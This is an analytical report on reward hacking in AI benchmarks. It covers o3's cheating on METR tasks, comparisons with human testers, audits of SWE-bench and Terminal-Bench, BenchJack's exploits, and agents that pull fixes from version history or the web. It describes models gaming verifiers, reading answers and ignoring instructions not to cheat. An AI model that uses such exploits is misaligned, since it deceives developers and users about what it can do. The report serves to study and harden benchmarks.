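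| Testers, none of whom used the exploit | 95% upper bound on how often such testers would use it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three clean runs are compatible with anything from an exploit that no similar tester would ever use to one that nearly two-thirds would use. The upper bound doesn't mean that the exploit is likely to be that common. METR's baselines have similarly few runs per task. Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful HCAST baselines for 76 tasks, an average of just under four per task, although the failed attempts add some information too.

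More testers would tighten the bound, but it would still apply only to similar people in the same role. A thousand helpful testers could finish without incident and reveal almost nothing about an agent that had learned to maximise scores.

Testers, like agents, may notice a gap without using it, so a designer can learn more by asking them what they noticed. If half of all testers would notice a gap but only 2% of those would use it, there is a 10% chance that at least one of ten testers uses it and a 99.9% chance that at least one notices it. The designer could therefore learn about the gap by asking one question at the end of each session, if testers recognised what they had seen and remembered to mention it.

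A single attempt can also be too short to reveal an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted an exploit in the word game Wordle and had AI models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Three of the five models tested in the wider study used the exploit in this setting, and they often needed several games to discover it. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. A tester who attempts a task once is like a model in its first game, when exploits were least likely to appear.

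### A pass looks the same by either route

Even if a tester used an exploit, the designer might not find out. A verifier that returns only "pass" gives the same result for honest work and for an unintended solution, so someone has to read the record of the attempt to tell them apart.

An unnoticed exploit could distort a human baseline. METR rates a task by the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which for two people who took 60 and 70 minutes is about 65 minutes. If a third person passed in five minutes by using such an exploit, the rating would fall to about 28 minutes.

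According to gentic.news, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours when it counted exploits as failures, and considerably higher when it counted them as successes. The human times were the same in both calculations. They provided a scale for the model's results but couldn't show which results came from exploits.

METR's search for cheating by AI agents shows how much work it takes to review records of their runs. On RE-Bench, researchers first inspected runs with unusually high scores. When they found cheating, they read every other run of that task and found much more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On HCAST, no score can exceed 1 and many are pass or fail, so cheating doesn't stand out. METR had another AI model flag suspicious HCAST runs, which people then reviewed.

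METR compared the AI monitor with the check of high scores on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither method caught everything. Both found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the check alone found one. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same calculation here gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than METR found. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it will be too low if some cases were hard for both methods to detect.

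METR does not describe a comparable search of its human recordings. It kept them for manual review, but Kwa and colleagues describe annotating 50 of them to study how people spent their time. The count of one human case therefore includes only cases METR knew about.

### o3 and people on METR's tasks

In METR's pre-release tests of o3, the model's reward hacking was concentrated in a few tasks. METR left out one RE-Bench task where it was unclear what counted as cheating.

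| Task | Runs | Recorded reward hacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 28 | 12 | 42.9% |
| RE-Bench: Optimize a Kernel | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
| RE-Bench: all other runs | 55 | 0 | 0% |
| HCAST: Number List Steganography | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |
| HCAST: File Recovery | 6 | 2 | 33.3% |
| HCAST: all other runs | 1,063 | 0 | 0% |

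METR recorded reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%). On Optimize LLM Foundry, the designers had assumed that a script would do its work while it was being timed. Earlier trials with people apparently had not exposed that assumption, though a single trial with o3 would have.

METR's human baseliners had a financial incentive to score well, and only one was known to have cheated in a similar way. METR calls this contrast stark, but its significance depends on which tasks people were doing, and the HCAST results don't clearly show that people cheat less often than o3. Kwa and colleagues count 558 human attempts across HCAST and RE-Bench, about 460 of them on HCAST. If people had cheated on HCAST at o3's rate of 0.7%, we would expect three or four cases, with about a 15% chance of seeing one or none.

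RE-Bench does separate them. If humans had exploited tasks at o3's rate of 30.4%, even 50 attempts would have produced about 15 cases, and METR would have found more than one unless it was hardly checking. Access to the scoring code probably doesn't explain the difference, because Kwa and colleagues say they gave agents the same resources as the human baseliners.

But the human baseliners had easier ways to cheat. METR notes that they could start their clocks late, and that a few did. Kwa and colleagues also discarded some attempts for problems such as using forbidden AI tools. Either kind of cheating would have made a person look faster or more capable than they were, without requiring them to understand the verifier. METR accepts that people might behave more like the models if the cleverer ways to cheat were the only ones available.

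### What developers checked in SWE-bench

Human review can also miss faults when reviewers read tasks without attempting them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 experienced Python developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the larger collection of software bugs that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from. Three developers rated whether each task's description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them reported a serious problem.

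The developers had no set question about tests that accept bad solutions. They could report any other major issue in an optional text box, and OpenAI gives easily gamed tests as an example. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, but its two main questions were about fairness to the solver.

Human review didn't catch all the unfair tests either. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered 138 tasks that had passed that review, and 59.4% of them had material flaws. In 54.3%, or about 75 tasks, the tests would reject valid solutions. Three developers had considered almost exactly this question for each of them and let them through.

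The audit provides no estimate of how many tests accept bad work. It covered tasks that o3 often failed, and o3 would tend to pass tasks whose tests are too lenient. This selection was a good way to find overly strict tests, but it would have left out many of the tasks where exploits are most likely.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro did look for both errors. One of its categories was low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass.

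| Review | Tests or instructions that cause good work to fail | Tests that let bad work pass |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for SWE-bench Verified, 2024 (1,699 tasks) | 61.1% flagged for unfair tests | Optional comment only |
| Audit of SWE-bench Verified, 2026 (138 tasks that o3 often failed) | 54.3% | No separate category |
| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) | About 25% | 9.4% according to engineers, 4.1% according to AI agents supervised by a researcher |

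The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in about 69 of the 731 tasks, more than twice as many as the AI review did. Experienced developers can evidently recognise a weak test when asked to look for one. The comparison with the 2024 screening is imperfect, because the benchmarks differ and the later reviewers could consult an AI system's analysis of each task. Accepting an incomplete fix is also a milder fault in a test than passing when nothing has been fixed.

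### People who look for loopholes

People regularly find unintended solutions when they have a reason to look. Speedrunners compete to finish video games as fast as possible, and many of their records depend on bugs that let a player pass through a wall or skip most of a level. Their communities usually treat exploiting these bugs as a skill and keep separate categories for runs that avoid major bugs.

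Capture-the-flag contests also reward any solution that works. Competitors break into specially built systems to recover a hidden piece of text, which earns full points however they obtain it. Teams often find a route the challenge's author didn't plan. Organisers call this an "unintended solution" and sometimes release a repaired version of the challenge during the contest. Challenge authors are often security specialists who expect an attack, so naivety about solvers doesn't explain why they miss these routes.

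Pay can lead people to take shortcuts even if they don't enjoy breaking things. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for a few cents each, do better by answering quickly when careless answers pay the same as careful ones, so employers add trick questions to catch workers who stop reading. METR's late clocks and early exits fit this pattern, since in each case the pay depended on something other than the work METR wanted.

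These examples show that people exploit tasks, but they don't give a rate comparable to o3's 30.4%. Speedrunners and contest teams take part because they like this kind of search, and they spend far longer on it than a pilot tester would. Successful tricks also become famous, while the hours other players spend searching without success go unrecorded.

### Role or species

The human evidence suggests that pilot runs miss exploits mainly because of the testers' role and incentives. Speedrunners and pilot testers are both human, but they differ in what they have agreed to do, what they are rewarded for and who is watching. A designer who wants people to find exploits therefore has to give them that job, as designers do when they hire attackers.

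But role doesn't fully explain why o3 cheated so much more than people on RE-Bench, because o3 also had information about what the designers wanted. When METR asked o3 whether an exploit it had planned followed the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. METR also added reminders to the instructions for Optimize LLM Foundry and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked it to use methods the designer probably intended.

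Other evidence on instructions is mixed. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found reward hacking in all ten of o3's runs on a training-optimisation task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction that described more of the situation cut this to three runs in ten. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven newer agents reward-hacked in 57.1% of runs, and prompts about validity lowered that by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

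A person who recognised a shortcut as invalid might refuse to use it out of honesty or fear of being caught. Training may have weakened any similar restraint in these models by rewarding whatever scored well. That difference between the models and people would be a result of training, and a person rewarded for years on score alone might change in the same direction.

No published experiment appears to have compared people and AI agents under the same conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, argues that a report of reward hacking should state the number of independent runs, whether the solver could inspect the scoring code, how the researchers decided what counted as hacking, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. METR gives most of this for o3. For people, it gives one known case but not the number of attempts. The people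 also differed from o3 in their pay, their freedom to leave and the other ways they could cheat.

A fair test would give people and agents the same tasks, with the same known gap and the same view of the scoring code. Researchers would tell half of each group to solve the task as intended, and the other half to get the highest score they could by any method inside the test environment. Everyone would have one task, a fixed time, no way to leave early for better-paid work, and a reward that depended only on the score. If role explains why people and agents exploit tasks at different rates, people told to maximize their score should exploit the task about as often as agents with the same instructions. A small experiment could detect a rate like o3's. If 30% of people would use the exploit, the chance that none of 20 people did would be less than one in a thousand.

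## Time, money and credit in benchmark construction

Getting people or AI agents to attack a task costs money, and a designer who is short of time may skip it. Some people in the field blame unforeseen solutions on this haste. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, writes that the growing market for test environments increases the pressure to ship tasks quickly, often without anyone thoroughly attacking the verifier. His opinion is based on his experience writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, since August 2025, and he doesn't compare hurried tasks with unhurried ones. *Terminal Wrench* makes the same claim in nearly the same words, but Bercovich is its first author, so it isn't independent support.

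A direct test would require figures for how long designers spent on each task and how many exploits were later found in it. Nobody seems to have published both figures for the same tasks. The available evidence consists of reported costs, studies of hurried software testers, and one benchmark whose history is unusually well documented.

### Who writes tasks and what they cost

Volunteers write many of the tasks in public benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 credits more than 100 contributors and reviewers. AI developers get training tasks from in-house teams, contractors and specialist suppliers. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies founded to sell training environments.

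Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. Several agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, while $20,000 is possible but rare. The environment can cost much more than the task. SemiAnalysis puts a copy of a website at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. These are estimates from people in the trade, some of whom sell tasks and environments.

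Other projects report hours instead of prices. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of 150 programming tasks that took open-source maintainers about 40 hours each. At the other extreme, AI can generate whole benchmarks, as in *EnactToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about what others know, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which turns records of people programming with AI into 242 tasks.

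| Tasks | Reported cost of one task | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | About 40 hours of expert work | The company's own statement |
| Tasks bought for training | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Interviews |
| EnactToM | $1 to $10 | Recorded computing costs |
| Tasks from programming sessions | About 1.8 hours of processing | Calculated from recorded totals |

METR paid at least $150,000 for human baselines and also spent money on a bounty and infrastructure, according to Kwa's comment under abstractapplic's post. He adds that METR made as few tasks as it could while keeping its error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create from scratch. This doesn't show whether cost also limited the care that went into each task.

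METR's spending gives a rough estimate of how much work the price of a bought task covers. Its baselines took 2,529 hours, so it paid about $59 an hour. At that rate, the 40 hours behind a FrontierCode task would cost about $2,400, more than the usual price of a bought task. A price of $200 would cover less than three and a half hours for writing the instructions, the reference solution and the verifier, and then trying to cheat. Cheaper labour and AI tools allow more work for the same money, but the price also has to cover the supplier's profit.

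Cognition comes closest to measuring how much extra effort helps. It reports that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro (a false positive is normally a bad solution that passes). But the company is comparing its own benchmark with someone else's, and the two also differ in who wrote the tasks and how solutions are graded, so the extra hours may account for only part of the improvement.

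Extra review time also helps catch exploits only if reviewers look for them. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, a domain expert challenged every candidate task and a senior reviewer decided whether to keep it. Many tasks went through two or three rounds, and only 45% of candidates survived. The experts checked whether the description covered everything the verifier would check, whether the task was feasible, and whether it reflected real work. None of those criteria covers whether somebody could pass without doing the work, so a task could survive every round with an exploit in it.

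Checking tasks takes a lot of computation and money even when AI does it. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* reports that creating and calibrating the tests used 58.2% of the text its models processed, compared with 32.1% for writing the tasks and grading criteria. The pipeline in EnactToM made about 13 attempts for each task it kept, which raised the cost per kept task from $0.74 to $9.70. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, saves money by running automated checks before people review the tasks. Its reviewers still rejected about a quarter of the tasks they saw.

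### What time pressure does to testers

A deadline could leave exploits in a task by making designers run fewer checks or by reducing the share of checks that are attempts to cheat. Suppose a designer with plenty of time would run 20 checks, including four attempts to cheat. Under pressure, they might run ten checks, including two attempts to cheat, which is the same proportion. Or they might keep all 16 ordinary checks and drop every attempt to cheat. More time wouldn't help a designer who never thinks of cheating.

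There is good evidence that time pressure reduces how much testers check. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (2018) reports two controlled experiments with 87 graduate students in total. The researchers measured coverage, the percentage of test cases that each student correctly identified. Time pressure significantly lowered coverage but didn't significantly change how students rated their own performance. After controlling for time pressure and experiment, the researchers found that students with lower coverage tended to rate themselves higher.

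A hurried designer may therefore not realise how much they have left unchecked, and so may see no reason to delay the release or warn users. But the experiments were about ordinary software testing, and a student who misses a test case hasn't necessarily missed an exploit.

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies reported that people under time pressure produced more per hour but did worse work. Results conflicted between settings, and knowledge seemed to matter. The review cites an accounting study in which professionals improved under time pressure while students got worse, so experiments on students may overstate how much time pressure harms the work of experienced designers.

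The review also found that time pressure usually comes from mistakes in estimating a project's cost, so haste may sometimes result from poor foresight. A designer who believes a verifier is nearly finished will set aside little time for attacking it, and will then have to hurry if problems appear. In that case, the same mistaken belief would cause both the deadline and the exploit, and a correlation between them would exaggerate how much harm the deadline did.

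The evidence that pressure makes testing more biased is weaker. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 testers and identified 20 influences on whether they test what a specification says or look beyond it. Time pressure pushed them towards confirming the specification and strengthened other influences in that direction, while experience made them more likely to look beyond it. Interviews can identify possible causes but not measure their strength, and these covered a single setting with dedicated testing teams.

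The Oulu experiment alone found no significant increase in bias under time pressure, but the combined analysis of four experiments found one. Time pressure therefore probably makes testing somewhat more one-sided, but much of the imbalance must have another cause, since the Oulu students who had a full hour showed it too.

Former employees of Mercor, which sells training data and training environments, told Gazetteer SF about unrealistic deadlines and teams working until 2 a.m. (*New troubles at Mercor*). These anonymous accounts describe one company and don't connect the deadlines to flaws in its tasks.

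### Terminal-Bench 2.0, where reviewers took care

If haste were the main cause of exploits, a carefully reviewed benchmark should have few. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025, after users had found problems in the first version. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, write that each task received "substantial manual and [language model]-assisted verification", but they don't say how many hours this took. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, add that the review before release included testing for exploits.

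Even so, the AI models in the audit by Zhong and colleagues found exploits in 13 of the 89 tasks, or 14 by the count in *Terminal Wrench*. The number may be higher, because *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) later reported 409 exploitable tasks across the same five benchmarks, where Zhong and colleagues had counted 323.

*Terminal Wrench* also reports that the models could exploit 36 of the 233 tasks (15.5%) in the larger, original Terminal-Bench collection, compared with 15.7% for version 2.0. The tasks chosen for the carefully reviewed version were about as exploitable as the whole collection. The two sets share 88 tasks, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The version 2.0 figure also rests on only 14 exploitable tasks, so the underlying rate for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. The review may have helped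 a little, but a substantial share of the tasks remained exploitable.

The search asymmetry explains at least some of these exploits better than haste does. *Terminal Wrench* describes more than 40,000 adversarial trials on 1,860 tasks, or about 22 per task, and the three models it used all came out after Terminal-Bench 2.0. Reviewers in 2025 couldn't have tested against those models however much time they had. They could have run more trials with the models they had, but it isn't known how many they ran.

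Exploits were not the benchmark's only problem. Within months of its release, users had more than 50 open reports of defects, and in May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues sorted the defects into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one:

| Defect | Share of the 28 repaired tasks | Would more time before release have helped? |
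|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagreed | 57% | Probably, if reviewers had compared them more closely |
| Something outside the task, such as a software package or website, had changed | 43% | Only by removing or fixing the dependency in advance |
| The environment didn't allow enough time, memory or other resources | 29% | Probably, by trying more solutions on more machines |

Most of these defects made good solutions fail, and only some of the repairs stopped bad solutions from earning credit. The counts of 28 repaired tasks and 13 exploitable tasks therefore measure different problems.

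Later versions received more scrutiny. Before releasing version 3.0, the team had agents try to cheat on the tasks and experts review them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a contributor, says a few tasks passed every check although nobody could solve them under their own instructions and limits. For version 4.0, the team fixed 19 of the 74 tasks and removed eight. Version 4.1 followed in November 2026 with more protection against reward hacking, according to Snorkel AI's *Data development* (2026). The team was still closing gaps after a review designed to find them, but it hasn't published exploit counts that would show how much the extra work achieved.

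### Stages that benchmark projects skip

Hao Wang, a Berkeley doctoral student who led a team that exploited eight agent benchmarks, blames how people build benchmarks. He told Buntz (2026), in an interview for *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that traditional software projects had explicit stages for designing the system, designing how its parts communicate, and reorganising the code, but that many current agent benchmarks "ignore those stages entirely".

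This is an expert's opinion, and the interview doesn't compare benchmarks that went through these stages with ones that didn't. Teams may skip design because they are in a hurry, or because they think of a benchmark as a set of questions rather than as software that somebody might attack, even when they have plenty of time.

A design stage should include deciding where the verifier runs. In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team moved it to a separate container, an environment the agent can't reach, and copied only the agent's finished work into it. The team says this prevents many kinds of reward hacking.

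But better architecture would leave many other exploits open. In *Terminal Wrench*, 2,243 of the 3,632 recorded exploits, or 62%, passed the tests with work that contained no real logic. A separate container does little to stop these exploits, because the agent submits exactly what the tests require. Only 428 exploits, or 12%, involved replacing or altering system software, although the categories overlap. Wang's explanation therefore seems right for tampering but not for the most common kind of exploit in these benchmarks.

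### Who gets the credit and who pays

Researchers who build benchmarks complain that colleagues undervalue the work. One interviewee in *More than Marketing?* (2024) said that conferences tend to reject papers that present a new benchmark but no new method, and that there is "no ROI on that for a PhD student". *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) likewise argues that AI researchers value work on data less than work on models. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter.

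Preventing an exploit probably earns even less credit than building the benchmark, because nobody sees an exploit that a designer removes before release. Someone who finds an exploit after release can publish a paper, as the Terminal-Bench auditors did, or get press coverage, as Wang's team did. This difference plausibly leads designers to check less, but nobody has tested this.

Bercovich writes that when a popular benchmark turns out to be hackable, its authors and the papers that relied on it lose credibility. This risk is greatest for benchmarks well known enough to attract auditors. He also says that much of the value of contributing to Terminal-Bench comes from getting concrete feedback, which gives contributors a reason to submit tasks to demanding reviewers.

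Users bear much of the harm from a flaw that survives until release, and some of that harm has been measured. In a conference abstract also called *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re examine the failed attempts on the 28 repaired tasks and calculate that 28.8% of the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, went on work that the repaired version accepts as solvable. Repairs also raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points and moved some agents by up to three places in the ranking, so anyone who chose between two closely ranked agents may have relied on a flawed comparison.

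Exploits create work for users too. After people reported cheating and reward hacking on version 2.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers began requiring a full record of every passing attempt and said an AI judge would check them all. They gave zero to attempts in which one company's agent had fetched solutions from the internet. Users also did much of the repair work. The company Z.ai helped fix 11 of the 28 tasks in version 2.1.

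In the market for training tasks, the buyer bears most of the cost. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that a developer spends $480 on computing per task in one training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. They conclude that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a good task. All three work for a company that sells such tasks, and their estimate relied on a forecast of how long attempts would become.

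Their figure still shows why a buyer and a supplier might want different amounts of checking. Suppose 16% of tasks are exploitable, the rate Zhong and colleagues found in public benchmarks, and an exploit wastes all the computing spent on a task. The buyer then loses an average of $384 per task, and would save money with any check that caught every exploit for less than that. A supplier who charges $200 for the task can't afford to spend $384 on checking it. The supplier will pay for a thorough check only if buyers can recognise a sound task and are willing to pay more for it. The buyer's loss could be larger, since a model that earns rewards from an exploit may learn to cheat on other tasks.

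Buyers seem to care about resistance to reward hacking, which Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named as the most important sign of quality. One supplier's founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Another said that the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks, because experts are easier to find than to manage. Users of public benchmarks pay nothing for the tasks, so the money has to come from elsewhere. In October 2026, Snorkel AI, which sells training data, raised its commitment to grants for open benchmarks from $3 million to $30 million. Grants like these could pay for more adversarial testing, but only if recipients choose to spend the money on it.

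## Reused templates and shared test code

Reusing parts of an old task is one of the easiest ways to make a new one. A designer who adds a task to an existing benchmark usually writes new instructions, a reference solution and some tests. The harness, much of the scoring code and often the environment already exist. The designer has little reason to inspect these parts, because they have already worked for hundreds of other tasks.

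The earlier successes of shared test code are mostly positive tests, which show that it accepts intended solutions, and perhaps nobody has checked what else it accepts. MLE-bench, for example, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, each with its own measure of success, and one shared piece of code applies all the measures. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a measure crashed without producing a score, the shared code did not treat this as a failure. Someone adding a 76th competition would probably think carefully about its measure but inherit this gap without noticing.

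Sharing code also makes a gap easier for a searcher to find. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular gap. A hundred attempts at a single task have about a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 tasks share the gap, a hundred attempts at each task have a more than 99% chance of finding it at least once. A system that learns from its rewards can then use the gap on the other 499 tasks.

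### What an audit of ten benchmarks found

Hao Wang, the Berkeley student who blamed weak benchmarks on skipped design stages, led the broadest audit of shared code. Wang and colleagues first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, an AI system that reads a benchmark's source code, lists its flaws and writes a program to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program had to run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

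The team ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. It reported 219 flaws, and its programs passed nearly every task on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any. The table describes each of the eight classes of flaw by what the designers wrongly trusted. Some benchmarks had two main flaws, so the last column adds up to more than ten.

| Class of flaw | What the designers trusted | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
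|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent won't alter the place where scoring happens | 4 |
| Answers supplied with the test | The agent won't come across the reference answers | 2 |
| Running the agent's input as code | What the agent submits is only data | 2 |
| Instructions hidden in an answer | An AI judge will grade the answer and not obey it | 0 |
| Weak text matching | An answer containing the expected words is correct | 1 |
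| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring code checks what it is meant to check in every case | 1 |
| Believing unreliable reports | Results that the agent could have influenced are genuine | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent won't misuse powers the task doesn't require | 0 |

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task. Isolation flaws tended to be of this kind, though there were relatively few of them. Gaps in the scoring logic were common, but an attacker usually had to exploit them one task at a time. A designer could therefore fix dozens of individual tasks and hardly change the share of tasks an attacker could pass.

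AgentBench, the exception among the ten benchmarks, fits this explanation. It combines several kinds of task, and BenchJack's program passed every task in the database part but fewer than 90% of the tasks overall. This variety seems to have limited how many tasks one exploit could pass.

The count of 219 flaws is less certain than the scores. An exploit either earns credit or doesn't, but a flaw that an AI system finds by reading code may not be exploitable in practice, and Wang and colleagues say some of the flaws are harmless on their own. BenchJack also used the eight classes to guide its search, so it may have missed other kinds of flaws.

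### Two audits of Terminal-Bench

Zhong and colleagues audited 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 (16%) exploitable. Their audit and BenchJack both covered an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. Zhong and colleagues could exploit 13 of the 89 tasks, while BenchJack could exploit nearly all of them.

In the first audit, models received each task's instructions and worked inside its environment without seeing the verifier. BenchJack read the code for the whole benchmark, so it could find a weakness in the design that all the tasks shared. The models also differed, but the gap between the audits' results is so large that most of it probably comes from the shared design. An audit that attacks tasks one at a time can evidently miss a flaw that affects them all.

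*Terminal Wrench*, which publishes the exploits from the first audit, describes them as specific to each task and therefore harder to fix than flaws in a harness. Each task in these collections has its own tests, so the tasks don't all share one scoring script. Still, Zhong and colleagues saw similar exploits across tasks and benchmarks. For example, 529 of the 3,632 recorded exploits involved reading the verifier's code or the answers.

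Part of this repetition may come from copying, since Zhong and colleagues mention that Terminal-Bench tasks share standard test code. Designers may also have made the same assumptions independently, or the three models may have tried the same tricks on every task. The five collections also overlap, and 238 of the 323 exploitable tasks come from one large collection, SETA. The repetition is therefore good evidence that certain assumptions are common, but weaker evidence that copying spread them.

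In both audits, the attackers were told to look for exploits, so the rates measure how many tasks a determined attacker can exploit. An agent told only to do the work would exploit fewer. The 16% may still understate the share of exploitable tasks, because attackers sometimes solved a task honestly when they could. About a quarter of the passing attempts recorded in *Terminal Wrench* were honest solutions, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the share was nearly half.

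### Answers left in the version history

SWE-bench is a clearer case of inheritance. Each task gives an agent the code of a real project as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug. Programmers normally store a project with its version history, a record of every change. SWE-bench's designers copied each project with its history, returned the files to their earlier state and cut the link to the online original. They seem to have assumed that this put the fix out of reach, but in some cases an agent could still recover it from the history, and agents did so without being told to look for exploits.

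Epoch AI describes the build files for SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks as virtually identical, so this one assumption affected the whole benchmark. Epoch AI released its own smaller, faster copies of nearly all the environments. The engineer who made them noticed that a model might be able to reach later changes in the history, and judged this "unlikely to be a problem currently" but possibly a problem with future models. Epoch AI left the history in because its copies were supposed to match the originals.

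So the gap spread even though somebody had foreseen the exploit. Leaving it open was reasonable at the time, since changing the environments would have made scores harder to compare with earlier ones. But the estimate of what models would do became outdated. Epoch AI's system now removes the later history each time it starts a task, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI built on the same general plan, had the same gap. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe how the AI developer Poolside encountered it. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public ranking. The team suspected reward hacking because the model's scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found that it was looking up the fixes in the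 version history.

The fault was in the benchmark's environments, not in Poolside's own set-up. Somebody had reported the problem to SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers the year before, and Poolside could have discovered it earlier by reading that report. Other users encountered it too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents finding fixes in the same way. VentureBeat reports an audit by Datacurve in which two Claude Opus models read the answer in more than 12% of the runs reviewed.

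Adams and colleagues then found the leftover history in related benchmarks. By 2026, the same gap had a different status in each copy:

| Benchmark or copy | What happened to the later history |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The maintainers removed it, with further clean-up in early 2026 |
| Copy stored by the company Cursor | Still there, because Cursor had saved the environments before the repair |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Reported in 2025, but still there when Poolside investigated |
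| CAIS's copy of SWE-Bench Pro | Hidden from the agent, though CAIS warned that the official copies might still expose it |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Still there |
| SWE-PolyBench | Removed from the published environments, but not from the code that builds them |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Mostly removed, but some later changes might still be accessible |

The SWE-PolyBench repair is especially fragile, because anyone who rebuilds the environments from the code will reintroduce the gap. Poolside sent repairs to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and to Harbor, a harness that many teams use to run both. Harbor's *cais/swebenchpro* page offers the repaired CAIS version as a separate dataset, so a team still has to know about the problem to choose the repaired version.

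Cursor, which makes coding tools, used an AI system to check 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model took the fix from the version history in 9% of runs and from the public web in 57%. When Cursor blocked access to the history and most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The 14-point drop is smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. Cursor found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks. If the model had needed to look up all of those fixes, its score would have fallen by about 55 points, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. Part of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the history and the web.

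After Poolside's team removed the history, its agents still looked for answers online, first on GitHub, where most of these projects are stored, and then in web archives and other sources. Any benchmark built from public bug fixes has this weakness, even if its designers write all of their own code, because the answers are already public.

### Copying an example's faults

Designers can also inherit a flaw by following an earlier design without copying its code. Scale AI says professional engineers built the environments for SWE-Bench Pro, so those engineers may have written new code that followed the older benchmark's method.

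In *Design fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) studied how examples influence engineering designers. They set problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. One group saw only the problem, while another also saw a picture of an example solution. Jansson and Smith counted how often features of the example appeared in each group's designs. In the measuring-cup experiment, they randomly assigned 15 mechanical engineering students to the group without the example and 16 to the group with it.

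Some of the examples had deliberate faults. For instance, the instructions for the coffee cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example included them. Designers who saw an example reproduced its features, including those that broke the instructions, more often than designers who didn't see one. This happened on all four problems, and explicit warnings against the faulty features didn't prevent it.

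The designers may have copied the example partly because they trusted the experimenters. An example supplied with a problem looks like a recommendation, and someone who wants to do well might follow it even where it seems odd. A published benchmark also looks like a recommendation, especially if leading AI developers already report scores on it. So trust and fixation could both lead designers of a new benchmark to repeat the faults of a published one.

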